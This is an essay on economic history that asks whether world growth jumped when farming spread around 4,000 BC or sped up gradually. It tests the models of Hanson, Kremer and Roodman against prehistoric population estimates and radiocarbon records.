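Hanson's own answer was that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches some minimum size, population density or level of technology. He also suggested a version involving chance, in which a larger economy has more opportunities to discover the new mode, so the discovery tends to come at roughly the same scale even though nobody could predict the exact date.

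If farming became possible only around 10,000 BC and began at about 2% of the size of the foraging economy, the fitted curve afterwards would be practically the same, without implying that apes farmed. A settled economy could also sustain faster growth because farmers can build up cleared fields, stored grain and animals from one generation to the next, whereas nomadic foragers can accumulate little that they cannot carry.

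But Hanson inferred the threshold, the scale at which farming became possible, from the date when growth sped up, so that date cannot confirm his theory. Having only two transitions between modes of output also gives little basis for judging whether the next threshold would lie at a similar distance. Karnofsky saw no very strong reason to expect new modes to follow a regular pattern in timing or speed, though he thought Hanson's extrapolation to a still faster mode was a reasonable best guess.

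The start of farming also cannot have depended on the size of the world economy as a whole. People in Mexico and New Guinea started farming without learning it from southwest Asia, and a larger population on other continents could hardly have helped them. A threshold in local population density is more plausible, but testing it would require estimates of each region's population before farming began there, which a single world series does not contain.

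## The case that growth sped up gradually and farming was no break

In Hanson's account, the economy grows at a constant rate within each mode, so growth can speed up only when a new mode takes over. The rival idea is hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises with the size of the economy. Each doubling then takes less time than the last without any change of mode, and farming is one large invention among many in a continuous acceleration.

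### Why more people should mean faster growth

Kremer derived this pattern in 1993 by adding a simple theory of invention to a Malthusian economy. Coming up with an idea takes the same effort whether ten people use it or ten million. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, a population twice as large produces twice as many ideas, and everyone can use all of them.

The Malthusian equations from earlier, rewritten without logarithms, give the population that the land can support:

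P = (A / y*)^(1/β)

Here A is technology, y* is the income per person at which births and deaths balance, and β measures how steeply income falls as population rises. So population grows 1/β times as fast as technology, or about three times as fast if β is a third. Kremer assumed that technology improves at the rate g·P, where g stands for the inventiveness of each person. Population therefore grows at the rate

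(g/β)·P

A world with twice as many people grows at twice the percentage rate. If 5 million people take 4,000 years to become 10 million, the next doubling takes 2,000 years and the one after that 1,000.

Kremer also tried weaker assumptions. If each idea adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, growth is proportional to P^(1−β), or about P^(2/3), and speeds up more gently. If population needs time to catch up with technology, income slowly rises and richer parents eventually have fewer children, so the theory doesn't require population growth to accelerate forever.

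### Kremer's tests

Kremer compared the population at the start of each of 37 periods, from 1 million BC to the 1980s, with its growth rate over the period. Each extra billion people was associated with annual growth about 0.52 percentage points higher (standard error 0.03). The fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the theory predicts, and accounted for 92% of the variation in growth. Three other sets of population estimates gave between 0.50 and 0.82 points. When he let growth depend on a power of population instead, his estimates of the exponent ranged from 0.9 to 1.4.

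This is strong evidence that growth has sped up over the long run, but it is very little evidence about the Neolithic. When longer periods are given more weight, the fitted line predicts that the population of 7 million in 4,000 BC would grow by about 0.004% a year. In Kremer's table it grew by 0.069%, some 18 times as fast. This error barely affects the regression, because 0.065 percentage points is tiny compared with modern growth rates of up to 2%.

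The same 0.069% is almost equal to the 0.073% average growth rate between AD 1 and 1600, when the population was more than 20 times as large. Hanson's farming mode would produce equal growth rates at such different population sizes. Kremer tested for a break in 200 BC. His weighted regression showed none, but the unweighted one suggested extra growth before that date, which he thought might reflect the settlement of new land, biological evolution or chance.

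His other, more original test compares regions that rising seas cut off from one another as the ice age ended, around 10,000 BC. These were the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have developed better technology, and by 1500 they had. The Old World had the most advanced technology and about 4.9 people per square kilometre. The Americas had cities and farming, but only 0.36 people per square kilometre. Mainland Australians still foraged, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and stone tools with handles. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If size made no difference, the chance that the four regions still inhabited would rank in order of size would be only one in 24.

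That makes it hard to believe that population has no effect on technology, although a larger landmass also has more wild plants and animals to domesticate. The comparison is less helpful for judging whether growth was smooth. When Kremer set his model to match the Old World's density in 1500, it predicted less than a sixth of the actual density in the Americas. The model also needed population to affect growth more than six times as strongly as in his regressions. One explanation he offered was that farming in the Americas may have been a group of related inventions, each making the next more likely, which sounds more like a burst than a steady climb.

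### What the smooth view predicts for doublings

David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, extended Kremer's equation to world output. Without depreciation and chance, it is

growth rate = s·Y^B

where s is a constant and B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is 1, growth is proportional to output, as in Kremer's simplest model. For any B above 0, growth accelerates. Using data from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so an economy twice as large grows about 1.46 times as fast.

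Starting from output Y₀, the equation has the solution

Y^(−B) = Y₀^(−B) − sBt

Setting Y to 2Y₀ gives the time that the first doubling takes:

T = Y₀^(−B)·(1 − 2^(−B)) / (sB)

The next doubling starts from 2Y₀ instead of Y₀, which multiplies T by 2^(−B), so each doubling takes 1/2^B as long as the one before.

| B | Length of each doubling relative to the one before | Successive doublings if the first takes 1,000 years |
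|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 |
| 0.55 | 68% | 1,000, 683, 467 |
| 1 | 50% | 1,000, 500, 250 |
| 2 | 25% | 1,000, 250, 63 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 1,000, 125, 16 |

On a smooth accelerating path, the fastest earlier doubling is always the most recent one, so a doubling can pass the four-times test only if B is greater than 2. The test is therefore a direct check on the gradual view, which fails it on the usual figures. In DeLong's preferred series, the doubling after 4,000 BC was 5.7 times as fast as the one before, which would require a B of about 2.5. With constant income, it was 17 times as fast, which would require a B of about 4.1.

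Roodman built his own output series, with income per person fixed at $400 until 10,000 BC and rising slightly with population afterwards. This series also passes the test, because output doubled in about 960 years after 4,000 BC, while the previous doubling had taken about 15,000 years. Yet his estimates of B for output, from four versions of the data, all lie between 0.43 and 0.63. Anyone who thinks growth followed this curve must attribute the jump to chance or bad data.

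### Adding chance

Roodman's full model allows for chance. At every moment, output gains from reinvestment, loses a little to depreciation and receives a random shock, which tends to be larger in a larger economy. The effects of luck also compound, because a good century leaves the economy bigger, so it grows faster in the next one.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) simulates 20 alternative histories that all start from actual output in 10,000 BC. One takes off by 3000 BC, while others still haven't by AD 5000. In a larger set of 10,000 histories, actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles. This result is weaker than it sounds because the simulated histories vary so widely and Roodman fitted the model to the same output series.

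He also plotted output against the number of years left until 2047, the median year in which output becomes infinite in the fitted model. Hyperbolic growth appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The actual series stays close to a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions "shrink to gentle ripples on a long-term climb".

Part of this comes from the choice of axes. On Roodman's scale, the millennium from 4,000 to 3,000 BC is only as wide as the 20 years from 1927 to 1947, so even a sharp jump looks like a slight bend. For an economy of the size he gives for 4,000 BC, his fitted model implies growth of about 25% over the next thousand years, but in his data output more than doubled. That gap is large, roughly two and a half times the typical random deviation over such a period, though one deviation of this size among 35 observations could still be luck.

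The data before 5,000 BC are too sparse to show a jump. Roodman's first two observations are for 10,000 and 5,000 BC, so five millennia of steady growth would look the same as a sudden rise at any point between them. His preferred data also begin at about the time farming did, so they include no growth among foragers to compare with the growth that followed.

Roodman started there because earlier figures are especially conjectural and because he suspected that language, which he dated to 40,000–50,000 years ago, had changed how ideas spread. But this choice leaves out the transition in dispute. When he extended the series back to 1 million BC, the model could not easily reproduce both the long period of almost no growth and the later takeoff, and only one of 99 simulated histories took off.

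The model does detect a break much later. For each date, Roodman refitted it using only earlier data, then checked where the new observation fell in the range of predictions. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of what the model predicted from data up to 1700. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though those fits included the earlier surge. Together, the three results suggest that nineteenth-century growth departed from the earlier pattern. He could not run the same check on the spread of farming because the model's estimates become stable only around 1500, once there are enough earlier observations.

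### Can one curve cover foragers and farmers?

Kremer's population figures allow a rough check that includes foragers. If growth follows a single curve, the constant s should be the same in every period. The solution above gives s for any period from the population at its start and end. The table shows s relative to its value in the long foraging period, for Kremer's proportional model and for a B of 0.55, which is close to Roodman's estimate for both population and output.

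| Period | Population (millions) | s if B = 1 | s if B = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000–10,000 BC | 1 to 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 BC–AD 1 | 4 to 170 | 9.4 | 22 |
| AD 1–1600 | 170 to 545 | 1.0 | 9.5 |

With either value, population grew far faster after 10,000 BC than its size alone would explain. Lowering B brings the two later periods closer together but widens the gap between foragers and farmers. Setting B to about 2.5 would put the first two periods on one curve, but growth after AD 1 would then be more than a thousand times slower than that curve predicts.

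The forager figures could easily be wrong, and growth may already have sped up before farming. If Deevey's growth rate for the 15,000 years before 10,000 BC is right, the step up in growth is about threefold with a B of 1 and fivefold with a B of 0.55. Language or better tools might account for some of this much smaller break.

Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, made a stronger claim for continuity. When growth is hyperbolic with a B of 1, one divided by population falls along a straight line. Nielsen found such a line from 10,000 to 500 BC and concluded that population never took off from stagnation. But growth then slowed from 0.25% a year in 500 BC to 0.06% in AD 500, and population moved onto a second hyperbola. So Nielsen's result supports gradual acceleration while farming spread, but it doesn't support a single curve for the period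 since then.

If growth was smooth through the Neolithic, Nielsen's equation puts world population at about 9 million in 5,000 BC and 11 million in 4,000 BC, where Kremer's table has 5 and 7 million. The two agree closely on 10,000 and 3,000 BC, so whether there was a jump depends on a difference of about 4 million people at the dates in between. Kremer took his figures for these dates from McEvedy and Jones, who seemed to him to assume that population rises after a major invention such as farming and then levels off. If that assumption influenced their estimates, it could have created some of the jump.

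### Doublings since AD 1, and a failed forecast

The gradual view fits later periods better. In the short essay *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano used DeLong's figures, without the adjustment for new goods, to list how long each doubling of output had taken since about AD 1. The doublings took 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20 years. The largest speed-up is threefold, between the doublings that ended in 1570 and 1765, so even the industrial revolution does not pass the four-times test. From the 1,000-year doubling to the 15-year one, each took on average about 55% as long as the one before, which corresponds to a B of nearly 0.9.

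Christiano concluded that growth had sped up enormously and gradually, but not evenly. About half of history, measured in doublings instead of years, fell within the rapid accelerations around the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He preferred to describe history as alternating between periods of fast and slow acceleration, both common. That is compatible with an unusually fast Neolithic transition, but his list starts too late to test for one.

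In a later comment on Garfinkel's essay, which criticises the historical data, Roodman moved some way towards the other side and called it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes. He denied that this would make explosive growth less likely. Each mode in Hanson's sequence is far faster than the last, and such a series can also reach enormous output in a short time. He added that the important question is whether B is above 0, not whether it equals 1 as in Kremer's model. But evidence that B is above 0 doesn't show how smoothly growth accelerated, and he knew of no simple theory that would generate separate episodes.

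Hyperbolic curves have also produced bad forecasts before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to 2,000 years of population estimates and extended it until world population became infinite, on Friday, 13 November 2026. They probably meant the date as a joke, but the curve had fitted the past well. The growth rate of world population peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and had halved by 2020, when Roodman wrote. He does not take his own date of 2047 literally either, and his model already overstates growth. For an economy as large as the world's in 2019, the fitted equation implies growth of about 7% a year, twice the actual rate in 2025.

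## The case that prehistoric figures are too weak to settle it

The readings so far differ on the shape of the growth, but all depend on the population estimates being roughly right, which Garfinkel doubted. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he examined whether growth had sped up in proportion to the size of the economy since the start of farming, as Kremer's model predicts, and found very little evidence that it had. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC ultimately come from "a single speculative paragraph" in an older book.

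Garfinkel was arguing against the smooth curve, which he compared mainly with a single step up in growth around the Industrial Revolution. But the objection applies equally to a jump around 4,000 BC, because AI Impacts and Hanson relied on the same population figures.

He also refitted the standard population data from 10,000 BC onwards, adding one data point at a time. The exponent that measures how strongly growth depends on size (Roodman's B) was not reliably above zero until about 1750. When he gave longer intervals more weight, the exponent was above zero for most of the period, but mainly because of a single interval, from 10,000 to 5,000 BC. Without that interval, there was again no clear acceleration until roughly the Industrial Revolution. The evidence that growth sped up between the start of farming and the Industrial Revolution therefore depends heavily on two estimates of world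 population, for 10,000 BC and 5,000 BC.

Even a clearly positive B would not show that growth was smooth. Garfinkel pointed out that an economy with no growth before 1700 and steady 2% annual growth afterwards would also produce a positive B. He thought several histories could fit the record, including Hanson's exponentials and a series of eras in which growth slowed until a breakthrough revived it. He thought the most likely alternative to the smooth curve was irregular growth within each era, with a rough limit on its rate.

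### How McEvedy and Jones reached their figures

The older book, *Atlas of World Population History* (McEvedy and Jones, 1978), is the source of Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC and later. McEvedy and Jones started from the density of gorillas, about one per square kilometre. They assumed that early humans lived about a tenth as densely, at one per 10 square kilometres of habitable land, because humans ate meat as well as plants and most of the energy in food is lost at each step up the food chain. Densities among Aboriginal Australians seemed to support this.

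*Homo erectus*, an earlier human species, ranged over about 68 million square kilometres. If a quarter of that area was habitable, it held 1.7 million people. Modern humans later roughly doubled the territory by moving into the far north, Australia and the Americas, and the climate improved as the ice age ended. McEvedy and Jones concluded that the population was approaching 4 million by 10,000 BC.

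They assumed only slow growth for the next 5,000 years because they thought the area under crops was too small to matter for the world total. They then put growth at nearly 50% between 5,000 and 4,000 BC and at roughly 100% in each of the next three millennia. Their figure of 5 million for 5,000 BC appears only on a graph. Kremer's later figures of 7, 14 and 27 million follow this pattern closely.

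Garfinkel's description is therefore fair for the world totals, although the atlas supports its figures with a little more than one paragraph. For Europe, McEvedy and Jones reasoned that forager densities had rarely reached 0.1 people per square kilometre, while early farmers usually lived at about one per square kilometre. As farmers settled the south and west, Europe's population rose from about a quarter of a million to more than 2 million by 3000 BC.

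It is sensible to estimate prehistoric population from how far farming had spread, but such an estimate can't also be evidence that farming made the population grow. The timing of the upswing in world population also depends on when the area under crops became large enough to matter, which McEvedy and Jones had to judge.

They acknowledged this, writing that nobody could test the hypotheses of historical demography, so statistical reliability was out of the question. In the introduction they insisted that "we haven't just pulled figures out of the sky. Well, not often." For 10,000 BC, they cited three earlier estimates with lower limits of 1, 2 and 5 million, all with an upper limit of 10 million.

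The result of the four-times test depends heavily on where in that range the population of 10,000 BC lies. Suppose that Kremer's figures from 5,000 BC onwards are right and that growth was steady over the previous 5,000 years. If there were 4 million people in 10,000 BC, the doubling after 4,000 BC passes easily. If there were 2 million, the previous doubling took only about 2,900 years, so the later one fails. The threshold for passing is about 2.8 million. If the population was smaller than that, growth may still have jumped, but earlier. If it was above 5 million, it would have had to shrink during the first millennia of farming.

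Their belief about the shape of population growth also influenced their figure for AD 1. They put the population at 170 million, while the five other estimates they cited averaged nearly 300 million. Their main reason was their study of the Roman world, which they thought provided strong evidence against higher numbers. But they added that 170 million also fitted better on an exponentially rising curve, which they believed everyone agreed was the best description of population growth.

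This choice matters for anyone who then fits a curve to the data:

| Population in AD 1 (millions) | Growth from 10,000 BC to AD 1 (% a year) | Growth from AD 1 to 1500 (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 170 | 0.037 | 0.060 |
| 300 | 0.043 | 0.022 |

Both rows use the atlas's own population figures of 4 million for 10,000 BC and 415 million for 1500. With the lower figure for AD 1, growth speeds up after that date, as the gradual view predicts. With the higher figure, growth falls by half. Christiano, who favours the gradual view, agreed that the acceleration could disappear if the AD 1 figure were off by a factor of 1.5, and that the real error might well be larger.

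### One set of guesses in many tables

Most estimates of prehistoric population borrow from one another, so their close agreement is less reassuring than DeLong found it. The research note for *What We Owe the Future* traces some of this borrowing. Like Kremer and DeLong, Maddison used McEvedy and Jones, both to fill gaps and as a major source for dates before 1500. McEvedy and Jones had relied on estimates from decades earlier, especially a 1948 work by Russell. The note concludes that very few of the datasets, if any, are independent.

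The French demographer Jean-Noël Biraben produced another widely used series, which begins in 400 BC. He collected published figures for each country, considered what was known of its history, drew a curve through the figures and extended it into the past. He said he had neither the time nor the means to look for new data. A smooth trend in his numbers is therefore partly the result of his method.

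In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, Guinnane (2023) criticises economists who run regressions on McEvedy and Jones's atlas. He considers its figures before 1500 little more than guesses for most countries, and notes that anyone who uses them misses better estimates made since 1978. He also objects that McEvedy and Jones often inferred a country's population from their view of its economy, which makes their figures a poor measure of economic growth. His criticism concerns the last two thousand years, and the figures for 5,000 BC rest on much less evidence.

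Blaxter's estimate of some 40 million people around 5,000 BC is the one large exception that DeLong noticed. If it were right, and about 4 million people were alive in 10,000 BC, the population would have doubled every 1,500 years from the beginning of farming. It would then have had to fall by almost two thirds to reach Kremer's 14 million in 3,000 BC. So anyone who accepts Blaxter's figure for 5,000 BC must also raise the later figures.

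### The test on HYDE's figures

Many researchers now use the History Database of the Global Environment (HYDE), which covers population and land use since 10,000 BC. Our World in Data's *Population, 10,000 BCE to 2023* draws on its 2023 release. But HYDE builds on older estimates. Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues (2017), in *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene*, took most of their population figures before 1950 from McEvedy and Jones, Maddison and the demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci, who had used Biraben for early dates. They also added many sources for individual countries.

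HYDE roughly matches the atlas around AD 1 but not for the early farming period. The *What We Owe the Future* note nonetheless calls HYDE essentially identical to the atlas, apart from better modern data and some regional additions. The table compares the atlas's figures, as Kremer used them, with rounded totals from HYDE's 2010 release.

| Year | McEvedy and Jones (millions) | HYDE, 2010 release (millions) |
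|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 2 |
| 5,000 BC | 5 | 18 |
| 4,000 BC | 7 | 28 |
| 3,000 BC | 14 | 45 |
| 2,000 BC | 27 | 72 |
| 1,000 BC | 50 | 115 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 188 |

If income per person is held constant, the jump in growth after 4,000 BC disappears in HYDE's figures. The doubling that starts then takes about 1,470 years, compared with about 1,570 for the one before it. Population doubles about every 1,500 to 1,600 years from 10,000 BC until 1,000 BC.

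Klein Goldewijk and his colleagues later raised the figure for 10,000 BC to 4.4 million, with a range from under 10,000 people to 8.9 million. The range seems to reflect a margin of about 100% either way, and its lower limit can't be taken literally, since people already lived on every continent except Antarctica. With 4.4 million and the other 2010 figures, the doubling before 4,000 BC takes about 1,900 years. Even with 8.9 million it takes only about 2,800 years, so the jump does not reappear in either case.

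An unusually fast doubling could still have happened earlier. HYDE starts in 10,000 BC, so it has no forager growth to compare with what followed. If the population grew from 2 million, as in the table, a jump at the start of the series would pass the test only if every earlier doubling took more than about 6,300 years. If it grew from 4.4 million, every earlier doubling must have taken more than about 9,800 years. DeLong's tables give different rates of forager population growth, so they can't settle the point.

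A jump in 10,000 BC would also be hard to attribute to farming, which was at most just beginning. Warming at the end of the ice age would be the more obvious explanation, and their effects would be hard to separate in a world total.

HYDE's steady growth is no more reliable than the atlas's jump. In the table, HYDE's population rises by 56 to 61% in every millennium from 5,000 to 1,000 BC, and by an average of 55% per millennium before that. Real populations face famines, epidemics and climate changes, so this regularity probably comes from joining a few estimates with a smooth curve. DeLong's 2026 guess of 45 million people in 3,000 BC matches HYDE's total, but that may be another case of shared sources.

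The latest HYDE release, described in *HYDE data for the Global Carbon Budget* (Klein Goldewijk, 2025), has new evidence on when and where farming began, from radiocarbon dates for Eurasia and the ArchaeoGLOBE survey elsewhere. This evidence should improve the maps of early farmland, but it isn't a new count of the people who lived there.

### Do curve fits find history or the compilers' assumptions?

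Recent curve-fitting studies seem to confirm that growth changed abruptly. Sojecka and Drozd-Rzoska (2024), in *Global population*, found that world population from 10,000 to about 800 BC follows two straight lines on a logarithmic scale, meaning two periods with constant growth rates. The lines meet around 4,800 BC, give or take 500 years. Population grew about 0.011% a year before that point, doubling in about 6,200 years, and 0.067% a year after it, doubling in about 1,040. A clean break between these rates would pass the four-times test.

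They combined several collections of population estimates, including the atlas, a Wikipedia table and a U.S. Census Bureau table that itself lists McEvedy and Jones among its sources. They then removed values more than three standard deviations from the general trend and smoothed the rest to calculate growth rates without large jumps from one date to the next.

Smoothing helps when errors are random and independent, because they partly cancel out, but it can't correct a mistake that several tables share. Removing outliers may even make things worse, since it could discard a correct estimate for disagreeing with the usual ones.

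Sojecka and Drozd-Rzoska list the resulting smoothed figures in an appendix to a second study, *Verhulst Equation and the Universal Pattern for the Global Population Growth* (2024). They give 6.7 million people in 4,000 BC, 13 million in 3,000 BC and 27 million in 2,000 BC, which are almost the same as the atlas's figures.

The date of the bend also comes from the atlas. McEvedy and Jones wrote that growth began to accelerate around 5,000 BC, and their figures imply growth of about 0.004% a year before that date and 0.058% over the next four millennia. A method that finds a bend within two centuries of that date has mostly recovered their judgement, so the fit is not separate evidence for the date. They may well have been right, because farming was still thinly spread in 4,000 BC.

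It is also uncertain how much growth sped up. A table in the first study shows population rising from about 1 million to 4 million between 10,000 and 4,800 BC. That requires growth of about 0.027% a year, whereas growth of 0.011% would have added only about 80%. If the table is right, growth sped up by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 6.

The smoothed series in the second study starts with 2 million people and falls just short of showing a jump. Its first doubling takes about 4,800 years and its second about 1,460, so the second is 3.3 times as fast. If the first doubling were measured from a few centuries earlier, the change might qualify as a jump, but that depends on how fast the population grew before 10,000 BC, a period for which the series has no data.

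The estimated date of the bend also differs between papers. The second study puts it around 4,700 BC, with a 4.6-fold increase in growth. In *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025) put it around 5,500 BC, with an increase of about 4.5-fold. They noted that this was soon after the sea had covered Doggerland, the land that once joined Britain to the rest of Europe, and suggested that a changing climate had increased the food supply. When the estimated dates differ by 800 years, it is easy to find an event near one of them that might explain the bend.

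Nielsen's continuous hyperbola was also fitted to compilers' estimates, but it has no bend in this period. The difference comes partly from the kind of curve each study fitted. When the early figures are few and may be wrong by a factor of two or more, two straight lines and one gently rising curve can both look convincing.

### Can a better statistical model help?

Roodman agreed that the data are poor, but replied that the debate still needs an explicit statistical model. Anyone can write population as some curve plus an error:

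y = f(t) + e

Here y is the population, f(t) is the proposed curve at time t, and e is the gap between the curve and the data. Unless the model restricts e, any curve fits, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline, which was Roodman's example.

The usual restriction is that the errors average zero and are independent of one another. If a curve has the wrong shape, its errors tend to come in runs, with the data above the curve for a long stretch and then below it. Researchers can test for such runs, and Roodman thought Garfinkel had been too dismissive of Kremer's regressions because Kremer had done so. Roodman had found no other earlier study that did this properly.

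This is a good reason to distrust comparisons by eye, including those that favour a Neolithic jump. But a test of this kind assumes that the data are measurements with noise. If McEvedy and Jones drew a smooth curve and other people read numbers from it, the errors will look small and well behaved for whichever model resembles that curve, and the test will favour that model because of the resemblance.

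A more careful model could include the uncertainty in each estimate and allow for related errors in neighbouring figures. If the population in 10,000 BC could have been anywhere from 1 to 10 million, such a model would probably leave many different histories possible. Garfinkel reached a similar conclusion. Roodman conceded that, with data this bad, it isn't obvious that sophisticated mathematics teaches us more than a verbal argument.

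Christiano thought that because the data are weak, people should mostly fall back on what they believed before seeing them, which for him was continuous acceleration with random variation. Garfinkel gave more weight to how differently foraging, farming and industrial societies worked, though he later said he held this view loosely and thought the two accounts about equally plausible. We can't tell from either starting point whether output doubled unusually fast after 4,000 BC.

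### What even weak figures can rule out

The uncertainty has limits. The highest estimate for 10,000 BC that McEvedy and Jones cited is 10 million, and the lowest for AD 1 is Deevey's 133 million. Even with these figures, population grew more than 13-fold in 10,000 years, doubling at least once every 2,700 years on average.

Growth at that pace can't have gone on for long before farming. Counting back 20 such doublings from 10 million people would leave only about ten people alive around 64,000 BC. So growth must have been much slower for most of the time before 10,000 BC and sped up at some point, even if every published figure is wrong by a large factor.

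But this leaves the timing open. Growth could have risen gradually over tens of thousands of years, jumped at the end of the ice age, or jumped when farmers became numerous. A doubling in 2,700 years counts as unusually fast only if every earlier doubling took more than about 10,700 years, and no world total for the ice age is good enough to show whether they did.

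## What radiocarbon dates, genes and skeletons say about population growth

Archaeologists and geneticists can study past populations without relying on world totals such as McEvedy and Jones's. They add up radiocarbon dates from excavated sites, infer past population sizes from DNA, and compare the ages at death of people buried in ancient cemeteries. These methods can show how fast some regional populations grew, or how many children women had, but not how many people were alive in 4000 BC.

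### How radiocarbon dates become a population curve

Living things take in carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, until they die. The carbon-14 left in their remains decays at a known rate, so a laboratory can estimate the age of charcoal or bone by measuring how much is left. Because the share of carbon-14 in the atmosphere has varied, researchers use a calibration curve to convert the result into a range of possible calendar dates, each with a probability.

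A summed radiocarbon record adds up these probabilities for many samples. More people light more fires and throw away more bones, so the total should be higher for periods when more people lived in the area. The curve shows only relative size, so it can suggest that a population doubled, but not whether it grew from 1,000 to 2,000 or from 10,000 to 20,000.

Older material has also had longer to rot or wash away, so even a constant population would leave a curve that rises towards the present. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, corrected for this by dividing the total at each date by

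N(t) = 5.73 × 10⁶ · (t + 2,176)^(−1.39)

Here t is the age in years, and N(t) is the relative amount of material that would survive if people had always left the same amount. By this formula, material from 11,000 BC is about 42% as likely to survive as material from 4,000 BC.

### Foragers who grew as fast as farmers

Zahid, Robinson and Kelly collected 7,986 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado, dropped 86 with unusually large measurement errors, and summed the other 7,900. Between about 11,000 and 4,000 BC, when people there lived by foraging, the resulting curve rose by an average of 0.041% a year (with a standard error of 0.003 percentage points), a rate that doubles it about every 1,700 years.

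Growth was very uneven. The curve stayed within a factor of 1.25 of its long-term trend about half the time, and within a factor of 1.5 about 90% of the time. Over a century, the population could grow or shrink more than ten times as fast as the long-term rate.

Zahid and colleagues then looked at published rates for other places. The population of North America as a whole grew by an estimated 0.05% a year, with an error of 0.03 points, and those of Australia and Europe grew at similar rates. The Europeans were farming or taking up farming at the time. Because foragers and farmers seemed to have grown equally fast in very different environments, Zahid and colleagues concluded that farming had not raised the long-term growth rate. They suspected that something common to all human populations, such as the global climate or human biology, explained the similar rates.

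This directly challenges the idea that farming was a separate mode of growth. In Hanson's fitted model, the foraging economy doubles every 224,000 years, but the forager population of Wyoming and Colorado apparently doubled in less than a hundredth of that time.

### What sixteenfold growth would mean

A population that grows by 0.04% a year from 11,000 to 4,000 BC increases by a factor of

1.0004^7,000 ≈ 16

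In Kremer's table, world population less than doubles, from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 7 million in 4,000 BC. If it had grown by 0.04% a year, it would have been eleven times as large after those 6,000 years.

So either the world's population grew much more slowly than that of Wyoming and Colorado, or the standard figures are badly wrong. If 7 million is right for 4,000 BC, sixteenfold growth implies only about 430,000 people in 11,000 BC, spread across every continent except Antarctica. If 4 million is right for 10,000 BC, growth at the same rate implies about 44 million people by 4,000 BC. That is six times Kremer's figure, but not far from the outlying estimate of 40 million for 5,000 BC.

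If the whole world grew at this rate, the doubling after 4,000 BC was not unusually fast. Earlier doublings would have taken 1,700 years, so a later one would have to take less than about 425 years to qualify, and even in Kremer's figures this one took 1,000 years.

But growth could still have jumped earlier, because it can't have been this fast for long before farming. Zahid and colleagues noted that if the population had grown steadily at 0.04% a year to reach roughly one billion in 1800, only a few people would have been alive around 50,000 years ago. They thought this rate could still fit a somewhat larger population at that time if numbers fell during the coldest part of the ice age.

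A doubling in 1,700 years around 11,000 BC would be unusually fast if every earlier doubling had taken more than about 6,800 years. But it would be too early for farming to explain, as would a jump at the start of HYDE's series.

### Can Wyoming and Colorado stand for the world?

The two states cover less than half a percent of the world's land. Zahid and colleagues measured growth there over the period when it was most clearly exponential. After 4,000 BC the curve levelled off and then declined until about 1,000 BC. Even if it had stayed level for those 3,000 years, average growth from 11,000 BC to 1,000 BC would be below 0.03% a year. Zahid and colleagues suggested that growth had slowed or people had moved away. The curve for North America as a whole does not show the same decline.

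The period they chose also ends when the jump in Kremer's table begins, so their main result can't show whether world population doubled in the following millennium.

People had also reached the Americas only recently in 11,000 BC. Forager populations spreading into a nearly empty continent may have grown faster than those in places where people had lived for tens of thousands of years. Australia is some evidence against this explanation, because people had lived there for a very long time and the curve still rose at a similar rate. But that estimate came without a margin of error.

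The European rate covers foragers as well as farmers. Shennan, Downey and colleagues (2013), in *Regional population collapse followed initial agriculture booms in mid-Holocene Europe*, fitted their trend to dates from about 8,000 to 2,000 BC across western Europe. Farming reached Britain, Ireland and northern Europe only around 4,000 BC, so for much of this period many of the people in the sample were foragers. The trend also combines population growth with the better survival of younger material. By Zahid and colleagues' formula, better survival alone would add about 0.016 percentage points to the annual rate, which is large compared with the rates at issue, around 0.04%.

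Zahid and colleagues also fitted a growth rate of 0.043% to HYDE's world population totals and called this an independent check. Those totals don't rely on the radiocarbon dates, but the early ones are largely compilers' guesses.

The most general objection is that summed dates may not track population. Farmers build houses and store grain, so each may leave more datable material than a forager does. Archaeologists also choose what to date, and famous periods and unusually old sites attract more funding and attention. Steep parts of the calibration curve can produce false spikes. The correction for lost material may also be wrong. Zahid and colleagues pointed out that omitting it only raises the annual growth rate from 0.041% to 0.053%, but over 7,000 years that changes total growth from about 18-fold to 41-fold.

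These problems make the exact rate doubtful, but they don't show that the standard figures are right. For the population of Wyoming and Colorado to have only doubled, more than nine tenths of the increase in the corrected curve would have to come from something other than population growth. The result is fairly good evidence that foragers could sustain growth much faster than Hanson's model allows, but much weaker evidence that all of humanity grew that fast.

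### Booms and collapses in Europe

A long-term average can hide short bursts of growth. Shennan and colleagues looked for these bursts in 7,944 radiocarbon dates from 12 regions of western Europe. They grouped dates from the same site that were close in time, so that heavily studied sites would not count too much. They then simulated how each region's curve would look if the true trend were exponential, using the same number of samples and the same calibration problems, and looked for periods when the real curve departed from the simulations.

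In 10 of the 12 regions, all but central and northern Germany, population rose significantly above the trend after farming arrived. The first booms lasted between 250 and about 1,000 years, after which the population fell back to the trend or below it. Many of the declines were about as large as historians' estimates of Black Death losses, 30 to 60%.

Archaeologists like to date the first farmers in an area, which could make it look as if the population boomed when it didn't. Shennan and colleagues replied that most regions show more than one boom, and that pollen records of forest clearance in Britain follow a similar pattern. Some declines may have been caused by migration to neighbouring areas, but the populations of Ireland, Scotland and southern England rose and fell at about the same time, so people were probably not just moving between them.

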